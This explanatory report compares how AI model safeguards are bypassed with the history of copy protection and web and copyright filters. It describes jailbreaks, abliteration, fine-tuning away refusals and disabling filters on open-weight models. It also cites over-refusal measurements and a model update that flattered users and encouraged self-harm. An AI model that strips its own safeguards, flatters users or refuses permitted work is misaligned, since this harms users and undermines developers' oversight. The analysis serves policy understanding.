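# Can safety restrictions on generative AI models be bypassed? The record compared with copy protection and content filters

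## What restrictions are put on generative models, and what counts as bypassing them?

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images, video, sound or computer code in reply to a request. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney both run on such models. A model that can explain how a virus spreads may also help someone who wants to spread one, so developers restrict what their models will do. They keep some subjects out of the training, teach the model to decline certain requests, and add programs and rules meant to catch the rest. How hard these restrictions are to bypass depends first on whether the model is on the developer's computers or the user's.

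### Weights, and who holds them

A model stores what it has learned in its weights. Inside the model, layers of small processing units pass numbers to one another, and each weight is the strength of a connection between two units. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model acquires its general knowledge, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. In post-training, developers shape how the model uses that knowledge and train it to refuse some requests.

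A model's finished weights are a file. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that this file is both information, which people can inspect and copy, and, on a suitable computer, a tool that can write an essay or sort messages. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. A model offered this way is called a served model. It stays on the computers of the developer or a hosting company, and users send it requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, run it, change it and pass it on.

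Between closed and open-weight models, some providers let customers fine-tune a served model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, without handing over the weights. A few developers publish their training data and code as well as the weights. Strictly speaking, only these models are open source; Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

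### The layers of restriction

The earliest restriction developers can apply is to filter the training data so that the model never learns a dangerous subject. They might leave out virology papers or, for an image generator, pictures of naked people. Every copy of the model then has the same restriction, and there is no separate safeguard for a user to disable. To bypass it, a user has to train the model on the missing material or supply that material with the request. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, count filtering among the most durable defences available. They concede, however, that a model with filtered knowledge can still work with dangerous information supplied by a search tool.

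Refusal training is also built into the weights, but it leaves the model's knowledge in place. Usually, people rate the model's answers, and further training rewards the kinds of answers they rated well, including polite refusals of harmful requests. In adversarial training, developers also collect or invent jailbreaks, which are prompts or conversations that get a model to do what it has learned to refuse, and train the model to resist them. Anyone who has the weights can undo refusal training by fine-tuning or by abliteration, which edits the weights directly to remove the refusals without ordinary retraining. Users of a served model can't change the weights, so they have to look for a jailbreak.

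A content filter is a separate program that checks requests on the way in, answers on the way out, or both. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a typical design, a filter called Jev that scores each request for harmfulness. Jev blocks requests that score above an upper threshold. Requests in an intermediate range go through to the model, but Jev checks the answer before the user sees it. Whoever runs the filter can switch it off, and the model's developer does not always run it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of providers' controls, records both arrangements. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs classifiers on its own servers that can stop an answer. In OpenAI's toolkit for building AI agents, the company that builds the application writes the filter's rules and can leave them out.

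Account checks and monitoring apply to the user rather than the text. A provider can ask who its customers are, limit how many requests each may send, search its logs for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can also reserve some abilities for people it has vetted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this approach for GPT-6 Astra, a model with advanced hacking skills. A small group of testers gets the full cybersecurity abilities first, while accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses more than usual. These controls all run on the provider's side, and only the provider can turn them off.

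The last restrictions are licence terms, which exist only in writing. The provider of a served model can enforce them by cutting off a customer who breaks them. Shevlane gives the early example of GPT-3, for which OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it judged case by case. The licence of a downloaded model may contain similar bans, but nothing in the file enforces them, so a user can bypass them by ignoring them, short of a lawsuit. Tse and colleagues also note that the original use restrictions do not reliably carry over when people upload modified copies of a model.

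### One request, two routes

Suppose somebody asks a hosted model for help in making a nerve agent. The provider may already have flagged the person's account. An input filter scores the request and will probably block it. If clever wording gets the request past the filter, refusal training should make the model decline. If a jailbreak defeats that too, an output filter checks the answer, and some providers can stop an answer partway through. An answer that gets through may still be poor if the developer filtered chemistry out of the training data. The provider can later find the exchange in its logs, close the account and train the next version to resist that jailbreak.

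Now suppose the same person downloads an open-weight model and makes the same request. There is no account and no log. The developer may have published a filter with the weights, but the user doesn't have to run it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) call such external safeguards trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. The model still has its refusal training, but the person can try any number of jailbreaks unmonitored, alter the weights, or download a copy that someone else has already altered. If the refusals fail, the only remaining technical restriction is whatever was left out of the training data. Tse and colleagues write that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. That is nearly right, but unless "safety training" includes data filtering, by their own account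 it slightly understates what remains. Of the five layers, only refusal training and data filtering still have any technical force after the download, and the user can alter the refusal training.

Some deployments mix these cases. A hosting company may serve an open-weight model with its own filters and account checks, but these restrict only people who use the model through that host. A provider that sells fine-tuning gives customers some control over a served model's weights, and Tse and colleagues warn that customers can override refusals that way too.

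### The comparison with copy protection

Digital rights management (DRM) refers to technical limits on how a buyer can use or copy a digital work. For example, a film on disc may be encrypted so that only licensed players can show it, and a game may start only after a server authorizes it. Many countries outlaw circumvention, the legal term for bypassing such limits.

DRM and model restrictions both try to limit what people do with something useful that a supplier has given them. They also use some of the same methods. For models that run on users' own machines, Shevlane lists licence keys that can expire and weights that work properly only with a secret key, and he expects licence keys to be less secure than the equivalent controls on a cloud service. Web content filters are less similar because they don't supply the material they restrict. A school's filter blocks a reader's access to pages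 that stay online and may be reachable by another route.

How far the record of one technology tells us anything about another turns on four questions:

1. Who holds the protected thing?
2. Does one break serve everyone?
3. Can the supplier repair the restriction after release?
4. Can the restriction tell permitted use from forbidden use?

Possession matters because someone who owns a film disc or has downloaded a model can work on it in private, with any tool and for as long as they like. A user of a model hosted by a provider has to attack it through the provider's interface, while the provider keeps records.

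The average offender needs less skill when someone else's break can be shared. One person who decrypts a film can give it to everybody. Likewise, Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and release the result for ordinary users to run. A jailbreak for a model that runs on its provider's servers can also be shared, as text, but it works only until the provider finds and blocks it.

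Casper and colleagues compare how problems can be fixed after release in two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a served model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model is open-weight and had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A website can take an open-weight model down, which deters casual users, but the copies people have already downloaded keep working.

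The fourth question is the hardest, and better engineering helps least with it. A person who asks about the weak points in a country's defences against biological attack may be a defence planner or an attacker, and both may use the same words. Copy protection has the same problem distinguishing a buyer who wants a backup from one who wants to supply strangers. Shevlane argues that no level of "how to" knowledge is enough for good purposes but not for bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could do nothing with it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them full use of it. A provider that serves a model can at least consider more than the words, such as who is asking and what else they have asked.

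### What "bypassed" can mean

"It can be bypassed" can mean at least three things. The first is that an expert got past a restriction once, perhaps after weeks of work and for a single request. The second is that an expert can do it reliably for most forbidden requests in a domain; a prompt that achieves this is called a universal jailbreak. The third is that anyone can do it easily, with no skill beyond following a link. The first is true of almost any security measure and is little evidence of harm. If the third is true, the restriction does almost nothing to stop people who want to avoid it.

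Tse and colleagues sort the people involved into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to those of the model's developer. If a well-resourced actor bypasses the restrictions on a downloadable model, ordinary users can then download the altered version, so bypassing in the first sense can turn into bypassing in the third within an afternoon. Hardware still limits who can run the largest open-weight models, which need expensive computers with or without the restrictions.

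Researchers usually measure the strength of a restriction by its attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that a model answers under a given attack. The rate means little unless the reader knows which attack was used and how many attempts were allowed. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a one-half chance over ten attempts would require a *p* of only about 7%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows how the same model can look fairly secure in a single-attempt test and weak in a ten-attempt test. The update's figure is also not a clean measure of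 jailbreaks, because it appears beside results on prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

The rate also counts answers regardless of quality. OpenAI reports that, in its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The remaining 8.5% and 41% are upper limits on how often the models gave useful help under those attacks.

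Attack success should be measured alongside over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would score zero for attack success. Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that the developer's own rules permit. The equivalent measure for a filter is the false positive rate, the share of permitted items that it blocks. In the Jev tests, the filter blocked 517 requests from a standard set of harmful ones at the input. It also blocked 181 unsafe requests and 24 harmless ones from a second set, which was designed to expose over-cautious systems. Refusal counts can themselves be wrong. When the model was tested without the filter, a keyword-based detector counted three of the harmless requests as refused, but inspection showed that the model had properly answered one of them, a question about pineapples joining political parties.

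Developers have begun to report how well a model handles unsafe requests together with how often it refuses harmless ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra improves on its predecessor in both. Two days earlier, OpenAI had warned that the extra checks around the same model would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Both statements can be true, since the model itself may refuse less often while the filters and monitors around it interrupt more often.

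## How has copy protection fared?

Film studios and games publishers have sold digitally locked products to the public since the 1990s. People have broken nearly every well-known lock and, in most cases, shared the results. But the locks lasted for very different lengths of time, only some makers could repair theirs, and a few locks made money for their owners before they failed.

### A secret kept from the person who holds it

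Encryption normally protects a message between two people who trust each other. The sender scrambles the message, the receiver unscrambles it with a key, and an eavesdropper without the key can't read it. Digital rights management (DRM) uses the same mathematics, but the receiver is also a potential attacker. To show a film, the buyer's player must unscramble it, so it must contain the key. The studio wants the buyer to be able to use that key but not read it, even though the buyer owns the player and can take it apart.

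Good encryption therefore solves only a small part of the problem. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, lists what else a DRM system has to do. It must stop the buyer from stripping off the encryption and passing the file on, and from cloning the player onto another machine. It must also enforce the licence and keep it attached to the work. An attacker who can't break the cipher can try to defeat any of these protections instead.

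Designers can hide the key in the player's software, seal it in a chip, or keep it on a server that sends it out when the film is played. Software is the weakest option, since a patient owner can watch a program run on their own computer, and theorists have proved that no general method can hide the secrets of every program. Even a perfectly hidden key doesn't help once the film reaches the screen, because a device can record any picture that people can see. When Biddle and colleagues wrote, a video-capture card that cost about $100 was enough to copy and share television programmes from a subscriber's set.

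### DVD and Blu-ray discs

DVDs went on sale in 1996 protected by the Content Scramble System (CSS). A title key unscrambles the film, and a disc key unlocks the title key. The disc carries 409 copies of the disc key, each locked with a different player key. Every licensed manufacturer received a player key, so any licensed player could unlock one of the copies, then the title key, and then the film. In theory, the design could also handle leaks. If a player key leaked, the studios could omit the matching copy from future discs, and players that relied on that key would be unable to show new films.

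In October 1999 a small group that included a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, released DeCSS, a program that saved the unscrambled film to a hard disk. The group had found a key that one maker of player software had hidden badly. If this had been the only weakness, the studios could have solved the problem by dropping that key from new discs. But a CSS key was only 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and the cipher was poor. Within weeks a cryptanalyst had published a shortcut that recovered a disc key in about 34 million steps, which took a home computer less than a minute. Copiers no longer needed a player key, so revoking keys would not have stopped them. Switching to a better cipher would have made new discs unplayable on every DVD player already sold.

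CSS, the encryption on DVDs, held for about three years, but that probably overstates its strength, because for much of that time few people had a reason to break it. Biddle and colleagues observe that it fell very soon after better compression, bigger disks and faster connections made it practical to share films. DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, then spread across websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, despite an American law against such tools. The DVD business survived, and Biddle and colleagues count it as a huge commercial success.

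The designers of the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects Blu-ray discs, learned from this. They used 128-bit encryption, whose keys nobody can find by brute force, and built the system around revocation. Each player holds a set of device keys, and each disc carries a block of data from which any player that has not been revoked can compute the key to the film. To revoke a player, the licensing body changes the block on new discs so that the player's device keys no longer produce the correct key.

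AACS has to exclude revoked players without filling the disc with keys, even when there are a vast number of players. It arranges the players as the leaves of a branching tree and gives each one keys that correspond to groups of other players. In a system of *N* players, each has to store about ½(log₂ *N*)² + ½ log₂ *N* + 1 keys, and a disc that excludes *r* revoked players needs at most 2*r* − 1 entries in its block. With a billion players, each stores fewer than 500 keys. The space needed on the disc grows with the number of players revoked and hardly depends on the number sold.

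AACS nevertheless failed sooner than CSS. Blu-ray discs went on sale in mid-2006, and by January 2007 a programmer had shown how to unlock them with keys taken from player software on a PC. The next month another hobbyist found a single key that worked on all the discs released so far. The cipher was intact, but secret keys had again proved hard to hide on a PC.

This time the makers could revoke the compromised software players, and they did so in the spring of 2007. Users then had to install updates to watch new discs. The makers also prepared discs with a fresh key block, but copiers had extracted the replacement key by the time those discs went on general sale. The two sides have repeated this exchange many times since. Revocation has two limits that no improvement in the tree can remove. It applies only to discs pressed afterwards, so discs already in people's homes stay unlocked. The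 licensing body also has to know which player leaked, and it has little evidence of that when a copier keeps the stolen key private and publishes only the unlocked film.

### Why one break is enough

These repairs all protect the next disc, and a pirate who wants last month's film doesn't need the next disc. Biddle and colleagues built a general argument on this point, which they presented, as LWN's *Microsoft examines the Darknet* records, at a workshop on digital rights management. By "darknet" they meant all the ways in which people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed round a school. (The word has since come to mean hidden parts of the internet.) They start from three assumptions:

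1. Some fraction of users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

The conclusion is that any popular work will leak and then reach everybody who wants it. Only the first assumption depends on the strength of the protection, and it is very hard to make false. Small chances add up across many buyers, just as they do across repeated jailbreak attempts. If each buyer independently had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the protection and sharing the result, a work with ten million buyers would leak with a probability above 99.99%. Cutting each buyer's chance to one in ten million would only lower that to about 63%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a mass-market product is much harder to protect than a military secret, a case that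 Biddle and colleagues expressly exclude.

They also distinguish two kinds of failure. A system is weak against "break once, break everywhere" attacks if breaking one player teaches an attacker how to break all the others, as happened with CSS. In a stronger system, an attacker must break each player separately. This helps the maker, but less than it seems to, because someone who breaks a single player can still release a film to the world. Freedom to Tinker (2002), a technology policy blog, called this second problem "break once, infringe anywhere" and read the paper as implying that copy prevention must be perfect to work at all.

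That reading somewhat overstates the paper's claim. Biddle and colleagues say that even sophisticated DRM is useless where copies travel instantly to everyone who wants them, but that even weak DRM works very well where people can share only within small, isolated groups. Real networks lie between these two cases, so the difficulty of sharing matters as much as the strength of the DRM. In 2002, sharing was still difficult. Courts had effectively closed Napster, the first big music-sharing service, by targeting its central index, and downloading a film took more effort than renting one. Biddle and colleagues expected sharing to get easier. They reasoned that even if the law closed every public index, students would still swap files with friends, and popular works would spread as those friends shared them with other groups.

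"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" also argued that stronger protection can drive customers away, because a locked song is less useful than the free copy it competes with. It concluded that sellers would do better to compete on convenience and price. The music industry largely came to accept this view, and by 2009 Apple was selling most of its music downloads without DRM. Video distributors kept DRM but moved their content from discs to servers.

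### Streaming video

A streaming service such as Netflix sends the decryption key separately from the film. When a subscriber presses play, the app requests a key from a licence server, which checks the account and the device. The server then sends a key that only that device should be able to decrypt, with rules on how long the key may be used and what picture quality is allowed. A sealed component on the device, supplied by a company such as Google, Microsoft or Apple, decrypts the video. On many phones and televisions, this component runs in a protected part of the processor. On other devices it is ordinary software, and services commonly send lower-resolution video to them.

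Satellite and cable companies had used parts of this design for years. Biddle and colleagues describe broadcasters that changed their keys every few seconds so that a stolen key would soon stop working. They add that a broadcaster's losses from a stolen key rise with the number of customers who share it. Streaming services can encrypt a film's key separately for each device. However, they usually encrypt the film only once, because a separate version for each subscriber would be expensive. One extracted key can therefore unlock the film for anyone who has the encrypted file.

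Pirated copies of new series still commonly appear within hours of release, taken either from a compromised device or from the picture on its way to the screen. But a streaming service can respond to a leak the same day by refusing keys to the type of device that leaked, requiring a new version of the app before the next film plays, or cutting the resolution that suspect devices receive. A disc manufacturer has to wait for customers to buy new discs and update their players.

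None of this retrieves a leaked copy, but the service can still protect the supply of the next film and its control over who uses the service. Someone with a pirated episode doesn't get the rest of the catalogue or the convenience of pressing play on a television. Subscriptions have sold well despite constant leaks, which fits the engineers' advice about convenience but doesn't show how much copy protection contributes.

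### Denuvo and PC games

A game is a program, so its publisher can build copy protection into the code, whereas a film pirate needs only the pictures and sound. Denuvo, made by an Austrian firm that belongs to the security company Irdeto, does this for PC games. Each installed copy gets an authentication ticket tied to the hardware of the buyer's computer, and checks scattered through the game's code test whether the ticket matches the machine. To remove Denuvo, a cracker has to find and disable those checks without damaging the game, then start again with the next game. By contrast, someone with moderate skill could defeat older disc checks in an afternoon, according to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*.

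Denuvo first appeared in 2014, on the football game *FIFA 15*. A leading Chinese cracking group, 3DM, gave up trying to crack *Just Cause 3* and warned that there might soon be no free games left to play. But by October 2017, crackers were breaking Denuvo's protection on major releases within hours, including *FIFA 18*. Denuvo's developers then recovered, and Tom's Hardware judges that they stayed ahead of crackers more often than not over the decade.

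VGC's *Denuvo asks to subpoena Discord, Valve and Reddit to identify hacker* reports that game pirates produced a new kind of bypass at the end of 2025. It leaves Denuvo in place and uses a hypervisor, a program that runs underneath the operating system, to intercept Denuvo's security checks and make it behave as though the copy were legitimate. Denuvo had been fairly strong against what Biddle and colleagues call "break once, break everywhere" attacks, because each game needed its own crack. The hypervisor method could be reused from game to game, so Denuvo lost much of that strength.

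*Resident Evil Requiem*, a horror game protected by Denuvo, was released in early 2026. A group bypassed the protection within hours, and an anonymous cracker called voices38 removed it completely in less than two months, according to Maruccia (2026) in *Denuvo removed from Resident Evil Requiem, improving performance over hypervisor-based crack*. In *Denuvo may have reached the end*, Maruccia reported that by spring every known Denuvo game on PC had a crack or a bypass, except for a small group of virtual-reality titles. That claim rests on a list kept by members of an online forum, which is unaudited but a reasonable source for what pirates can obtain.

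A bypass is still a worse product than a full crack. According to Tom's Hardware, players must switch off almost all of Windows' low-level security and give the pirates' own software complete control of the computer. Careful people won't do that to save the price of a game. A full crack requires neither step, so the cracker does the hard work once and players only download the result. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, describes these older-style cracks as popular for this reason and reports that voices38 released five in one day in September 2026.

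Irdeto, Denuvo's maker, has responded with new versions and a lawsuit. Soon after the bypasses appeared, it told reporters that it was preparing updated protection for the affected games, according to The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Been Broken*. In September, it sued voices38 in California over 26 games. It did not know who voices38 was, so it later asked the court for permission to demand identifying details from Discord, Reddit and Valve. DenuvOwO, a group responsible for many of the bypasses, disbanded, reportedly because of the case.

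Despite announcements of Denuvo's death, in late 2026 it could still sometimes delay a usable copy of a game by several weeks, though it no longer kept games locked for good. GSMinfo's *Microsoft разрабатывает новую систему защиты для Windows 11* reports that an updated Denuvo on *Star Wars: Galactic Racer* withstood the usual bypass in October, until an improved one appeared at the end of the month and a full crack followed in November. eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero’s Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked* reports that voices38 cracked the action game in less than a month.

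In November, Microsoft announced a Windows feature, due for full release in 2027, that lets a program check whether a computer's main security protections are on and refuse to run if they aren't. This would hinder any bypass that needs those protections off. It would do little against a full crack, because the cracker could remove the new check along with the rest of Denuvo. According to GSMinfo, Denuvo has not said whether it will use the feature.

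### What a few weeks are worth

Whether delaying a crack by several weeks counts as a failure depends on when a game earns its money. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, tried to measure this. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* describes his sample as 86 Denuvo-protected games released on the Steam store between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, so he inferred them from player counts and the number of new user reviews. Crackers broke the protection on some of these games at once, on some after months and on some not at all. Volckmann used these differences in timing to estimate what each cracked game would have earned had its protection held.

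The loss depended heavily on how soon after release a game was cracked. WN Hub's *Study* (2024) reports Volckmann's estimates that a crack costs a game about 20% of its total revenue if it appears in the week of release, 5% if it appears six weeks after release, and close to nothing after twelve weeks. He concludes that Denuvo protects 15% of total revenue on average, with a median of 20%, and that publishers have little reason to keep it beyond three months.

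A simple model accounts for this pattern. Let *d* be the fraction of weekly revenue that a crack takes away, and *R*(*t*) the fraction of a game's lifetime revenue still to come in week *t*. The total loss from a crack in week *t* is *d* × *R*(*t*). KitGuru puts the weekly loss at about 19%. At release all the revenue is still to come, so the total loss should be 19%, close to the reported 20%. A loss of 5% at week six implies that about a quarter of the revenue remained (0.05 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.26). The loss can shrink over time even if piracy stays just as attractive, because less revenue remains.

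The estimate depends on the timing of cracks being roughly random. If crackers went first for games whose sales were about to collapse anyway, the estimate would wrongly attribute the collapse to piracy. Volckmann found that a game's observable characteristics didn't predict how soon it was cracked. That is somewhat reassuring, but crackers could still have acted on something they knew that his data didn't include.

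A second limitation, which seems to me more important for a publisher deciding whether to buy Denuvo, is that every game in the sample had it. The comparison therefore leaves out customers who refuse to buy any game with Denuvo, as well as the fee that publishers pay. The 15% measures the value of Denuvo staying unbroken once a game has it, and the net gain from adding it could be much smaller. heise online's *Games* quotes Volckmann on what publishers might gain from buyers who strongly dislike DRM if they remove it later.

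The sample also ends before the hypervisor bypasses appeared. *Resident Evil Requiem* sold five million copies in its first five days although a bypass was available within hours. We can't tell from this whether piracy reduced sales, because nobody knows how many copies the game would have sold otherwise, and the total includes consoles, where the bypass doesn't work. Many players may also have avoided the bypass because of what it does to their computers. Volckmann's figures remain the better evidence, and on those figures a game's maker needs protection for only about twelve weeks. That result depends on games losing most of their commercial value within a season, so something that stays valuable for years would need longer protection.

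### Game consoles

Copy protection on game consoles has the best record of any sold to the public. Biddle and colleagues gave a reason in 2002 why a program might be easier to protect than a film. A film player has to hide a secret, while a machine that refuses to run unauthorised programs only has to resist alteration. They added that people had broken every software protection deployed by then.

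A console maker has the advantage of designing the machine that plays the games. When a modern console starts, a small program fixed permanently in the chip, the boot ROM, checks the digital signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the game, in a sequence called a chain of trust. The manufacturer keeps the private key that makes valid signatures and never puts it in the console, so a buyer can't find it by taking the machine apart. While a pirated film plays on any screen, a pirated console game is of little use unless the player also has a console altered to accept it.

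Protections built into game consoles have sometimes failed. Sony made a mathematical mistake when it signed software for the PlayStation 3, and in 2010 hackers showed that they could work out the private key from the signatures. Researchers found a flaw in the Nintendo Switch's boot ROM about a year after the console's launch. Nintendo could correct the chip in newly made consoles but not in the millions it had already sold. Attackers defeated the protection on Microsoft's Xbox 360 by disturbing the processor's electrical signals at the right moment.

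The Xbox One, which Microsoft launched in November 2013, did far better. Pure Xbox (2026) reports that Tony Chen, one of its security engineers, gave a public talk in 2019 on how the team had protected the console, and that it stayed secure for years afterward. In March 2026, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated an attack called Bliss at the RE//verse security conference. The attack briefly disturbs the processor's power supply so that the chip skips parts of its start-up checks. TechSpot calls this the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences, which doesn't rule out earlier private breaches or lesser flaws in its software.

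Reports that the Xbox One has "finally been hacked" are therefore correct, but owners can't just download the hack; each has to work on the hardware of their own console. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* says that finding the right timing took roughly 100,000 to several million restarts per campaign, guided by measurements of the console's power use and other signals. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes the hack as limited to the original model and impractical for widespread use. But Microsoft can't fix the flaw, because it is in code that is physically part of the chip.

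Engineering may not fully explain those twelve years. Microsoft let owners run their own software on the console in a developer mode, which removed one of the usual motives for breaking in, and it sold many of the same games for PCs, where pirates had easier targets. The protection still did what a games company needs, since Microsoft replaced the Xbox One with a new generation of consoles in November 2020, more than five years before anyone publicly broke the older console's hardware.

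## How have content filters fared, on the web and in image generators?

A console checks a game's signature with a short calculation that shows whether it is valid, and it rarely rejects a legitimate game. A content filter has to sort material by its meaning, and nobody has a formula for identifying pornography or a dangerous question. Filters therefore rely on stand-ins, such as certain words, a web address, or one picture's resemblance to another. As a result, they regularly block material their owners meant to allow and miss material their owners meant to block.

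Lawyers call the two errors overblocking and underblocking. They argued about both more than twenty years ago in an American case over library computers, and the trial court examined filters unusually closely.

### Filters in public libraries

The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which Congress passed in 2000, requires public libraries that accept federal help with internet access to run software that blocks obscene images and child pornography for everyone, and images harmful to minors for children. A group of libraries, library users and website publishers sued. In 2002 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania heard experts from both sides who had tried to measure how often the leading filters made errors.

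Those filters worked mainly from lists. A company sorted web addresses into categories such as "Sex" or "Nudity", and each library chose which categories to block. The web then had about two billion pages and gained 1.5 million a day, far more than staff could read, so the companies took shortcuts. They often judged a whole site by its front page. One product, N2H2, put every page of the magazine Salon under "Sex, Profanity" because Salon ran a regular column on sexual issues. Some companies blocked numeric addresses that thousands of unrelated sites might share. They also blocked translation services and archives of old pages, though nearly everything on them was harmless, because readers could use them to see a blocked page under another address.

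The court found that a filter can reduce overblocking (blocking harmless pages) only by increasing underblocking (missing pornography), and vice versa. A program that blocks every page containing the word "sex" will miss little pornography but block many other pages, while one that looks for a longer and more explicit phrase will do the reverse. A filter could easily avoid all overblocking by blocking only one pornographic site, or all underblocking by allowing only the *Sesame Street* site, but it would be useless.

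Cory Finnell, an expert witness for the government, examined the sites that filters had blocked in three libraries and judged each block by the filter company's own definitions.

| Library | Filter | Sites rightly blocked | Sites wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma, Washington | Cyber Patrol | 783 | 53 | 6.34% |
| Westerville, Ohio | Websense | 158 | 27 | 14.59% |
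| Greenville, South Carolina | N2H2 | 1,520 | 87 | 5.41% |

The court treated these percentages as minimum estimates. Library users knew about the filters and may have avoided borderline sites. Finnell counted each blocked site once, however many people had tried to visit it. He also judged blocks by the companies' definitions, which were much broader than the law's, so he counted a block as correct even if it stopped an adult from seeing a legal nude photograph. However, the percentages are shares of the blocked sites. The false positive rate, the share of permissible sites that a filter blocks, was probably far lower, because library users visited many more sites than the filters blocked.

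The court rejected Finnell's low figures for underblocking because he had divided by the wrong total. Of the unblocked sites he sampled, he found that only 1 of 159 in Westerville and 3 of 254 in Greenville should have been blocked. But a filter can score well by this method simply because most of the web isn't pornographic. Suppose that library users visit 1,010 sites, of which 10 are pornographic, and the filter misses 2 of the 10. It has missed 20% of the pornographic sites, but Finnell's method would divide those 2 sites by the 1,002 that the filter let through and report 0.2%.

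Benjamin Edelman, a student who testified for the other side, ran more than 500,000 web addresses through four filters. He took them from parts of the Yahoo directory, such as "Government", that should have had nothing to do with sex. He found 6,777 that at least one filter blocked, including the pages of a Christian orphanage in Honduras and of a Buddhist nun who wanted to build a nunnery. Reviewers with library experience checked a random sample of 699 and judged 67.8% suitable for a public library. The court accepted that the filters had wrongly blocked at least a few thousand of the addresses on Edelman's list.

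Edelman's list also showed how well the companies corrected their filters. After he published it, an employee of Cyber Patrol's maker looked it up, and the company unblocked nearly 93% of the listed pages its filter had blocked. When Edelman tested again in early 2002, N2H2 still blocked 55% of the listed pages it had originally blocked, and Websense 76%. A filter company can correct a mistake for all its customers by changing its blocklist, while a maker of film discs can't change discs it has already sold. But someone has to find the mistake first, and the company has to be willing to fix it.

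The trial court struck the law down. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three, without a majority opinion, in *United States v. American Library Assn., Inc.* (2003). Four justices reasoned that libraries already leave pornography out of their book collections and may do the same online. They accepted that filters overblock, but said users could easily have them switched off. Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the result, saw little basis for the challenge if a librarian would unblock a site for an adult without significant delay. He left open a later challenge if libraries proved unable or unwilling to do so.

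CIPA therefore survived largely because librarians could turn off the filter. AI providers make a similar exception when they give vetted users access to a hosted model's restricted abilities, but the provider decides who qualifies, whereas CIPA lets a library turn off the filter for any adult with a lawful purpose.

### Content ID

YouTube's copyright filter, Content ID, compares each uploaded video with reference copies supplied by film studios, record companies and other copyright owners. If it finds a match, it makes a claim on the owner's behalf, and the owner can block the video, track its audience figures or collect its advertising revenue. Matching recordings is a narrower task than judging what a web page is about, so one would expect Content ID to make fewer mistakes.

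YouTube's Content ID system made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which summarises YouTube's latest transparency report. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the claims (0.51%) and won 67.42% of those disputes, or about 8.7 million, which is 0.35% of all claims. Some uploaders appealed after the claimant rejected their dispute, and 75% of them won.

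Content ID's true error rate could be higher or lower than 0.35%. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that an uploader wins a dispute if the claimant releases the claim or fails to respond within 30 days, so some of the 8.7 million may have been valid claims that nobody defended. But many bad claims probably never led to a dispute. Copyright owners chose to collect advertising revenue in over 90% of cases, and an uploader whose video earns nothing loses nothing by ignoring such a claim. Uploaders challenged 9.9% of the removals that copyright owners requested through YouTube's public web form, where they stood to lose the video itself. This suggests that people object much more often when they have something to lose, although the form also attracts more abuse, which may explain part of the difference.

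Uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims in YouTube's Content ID system in 2024 and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Uploaders are therefore not clearly more likely to accept a claim made by a person, though people may be handling the harder cases.

A correct match doesn't settle whether a video is legal, since a critic may have the right to show a film clip in a review. Engadget's *YouTube says most disputed copyright claims are resolved in the uploader's favor* reported in 2021 that YouTube had conceded that matching technology can't account for exceptions such as fair use. Content ID also misses plain piracy. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes unauthorised uploads that drew more than 250 million views in total, including Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch*, which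 over 200,000 people had watched.

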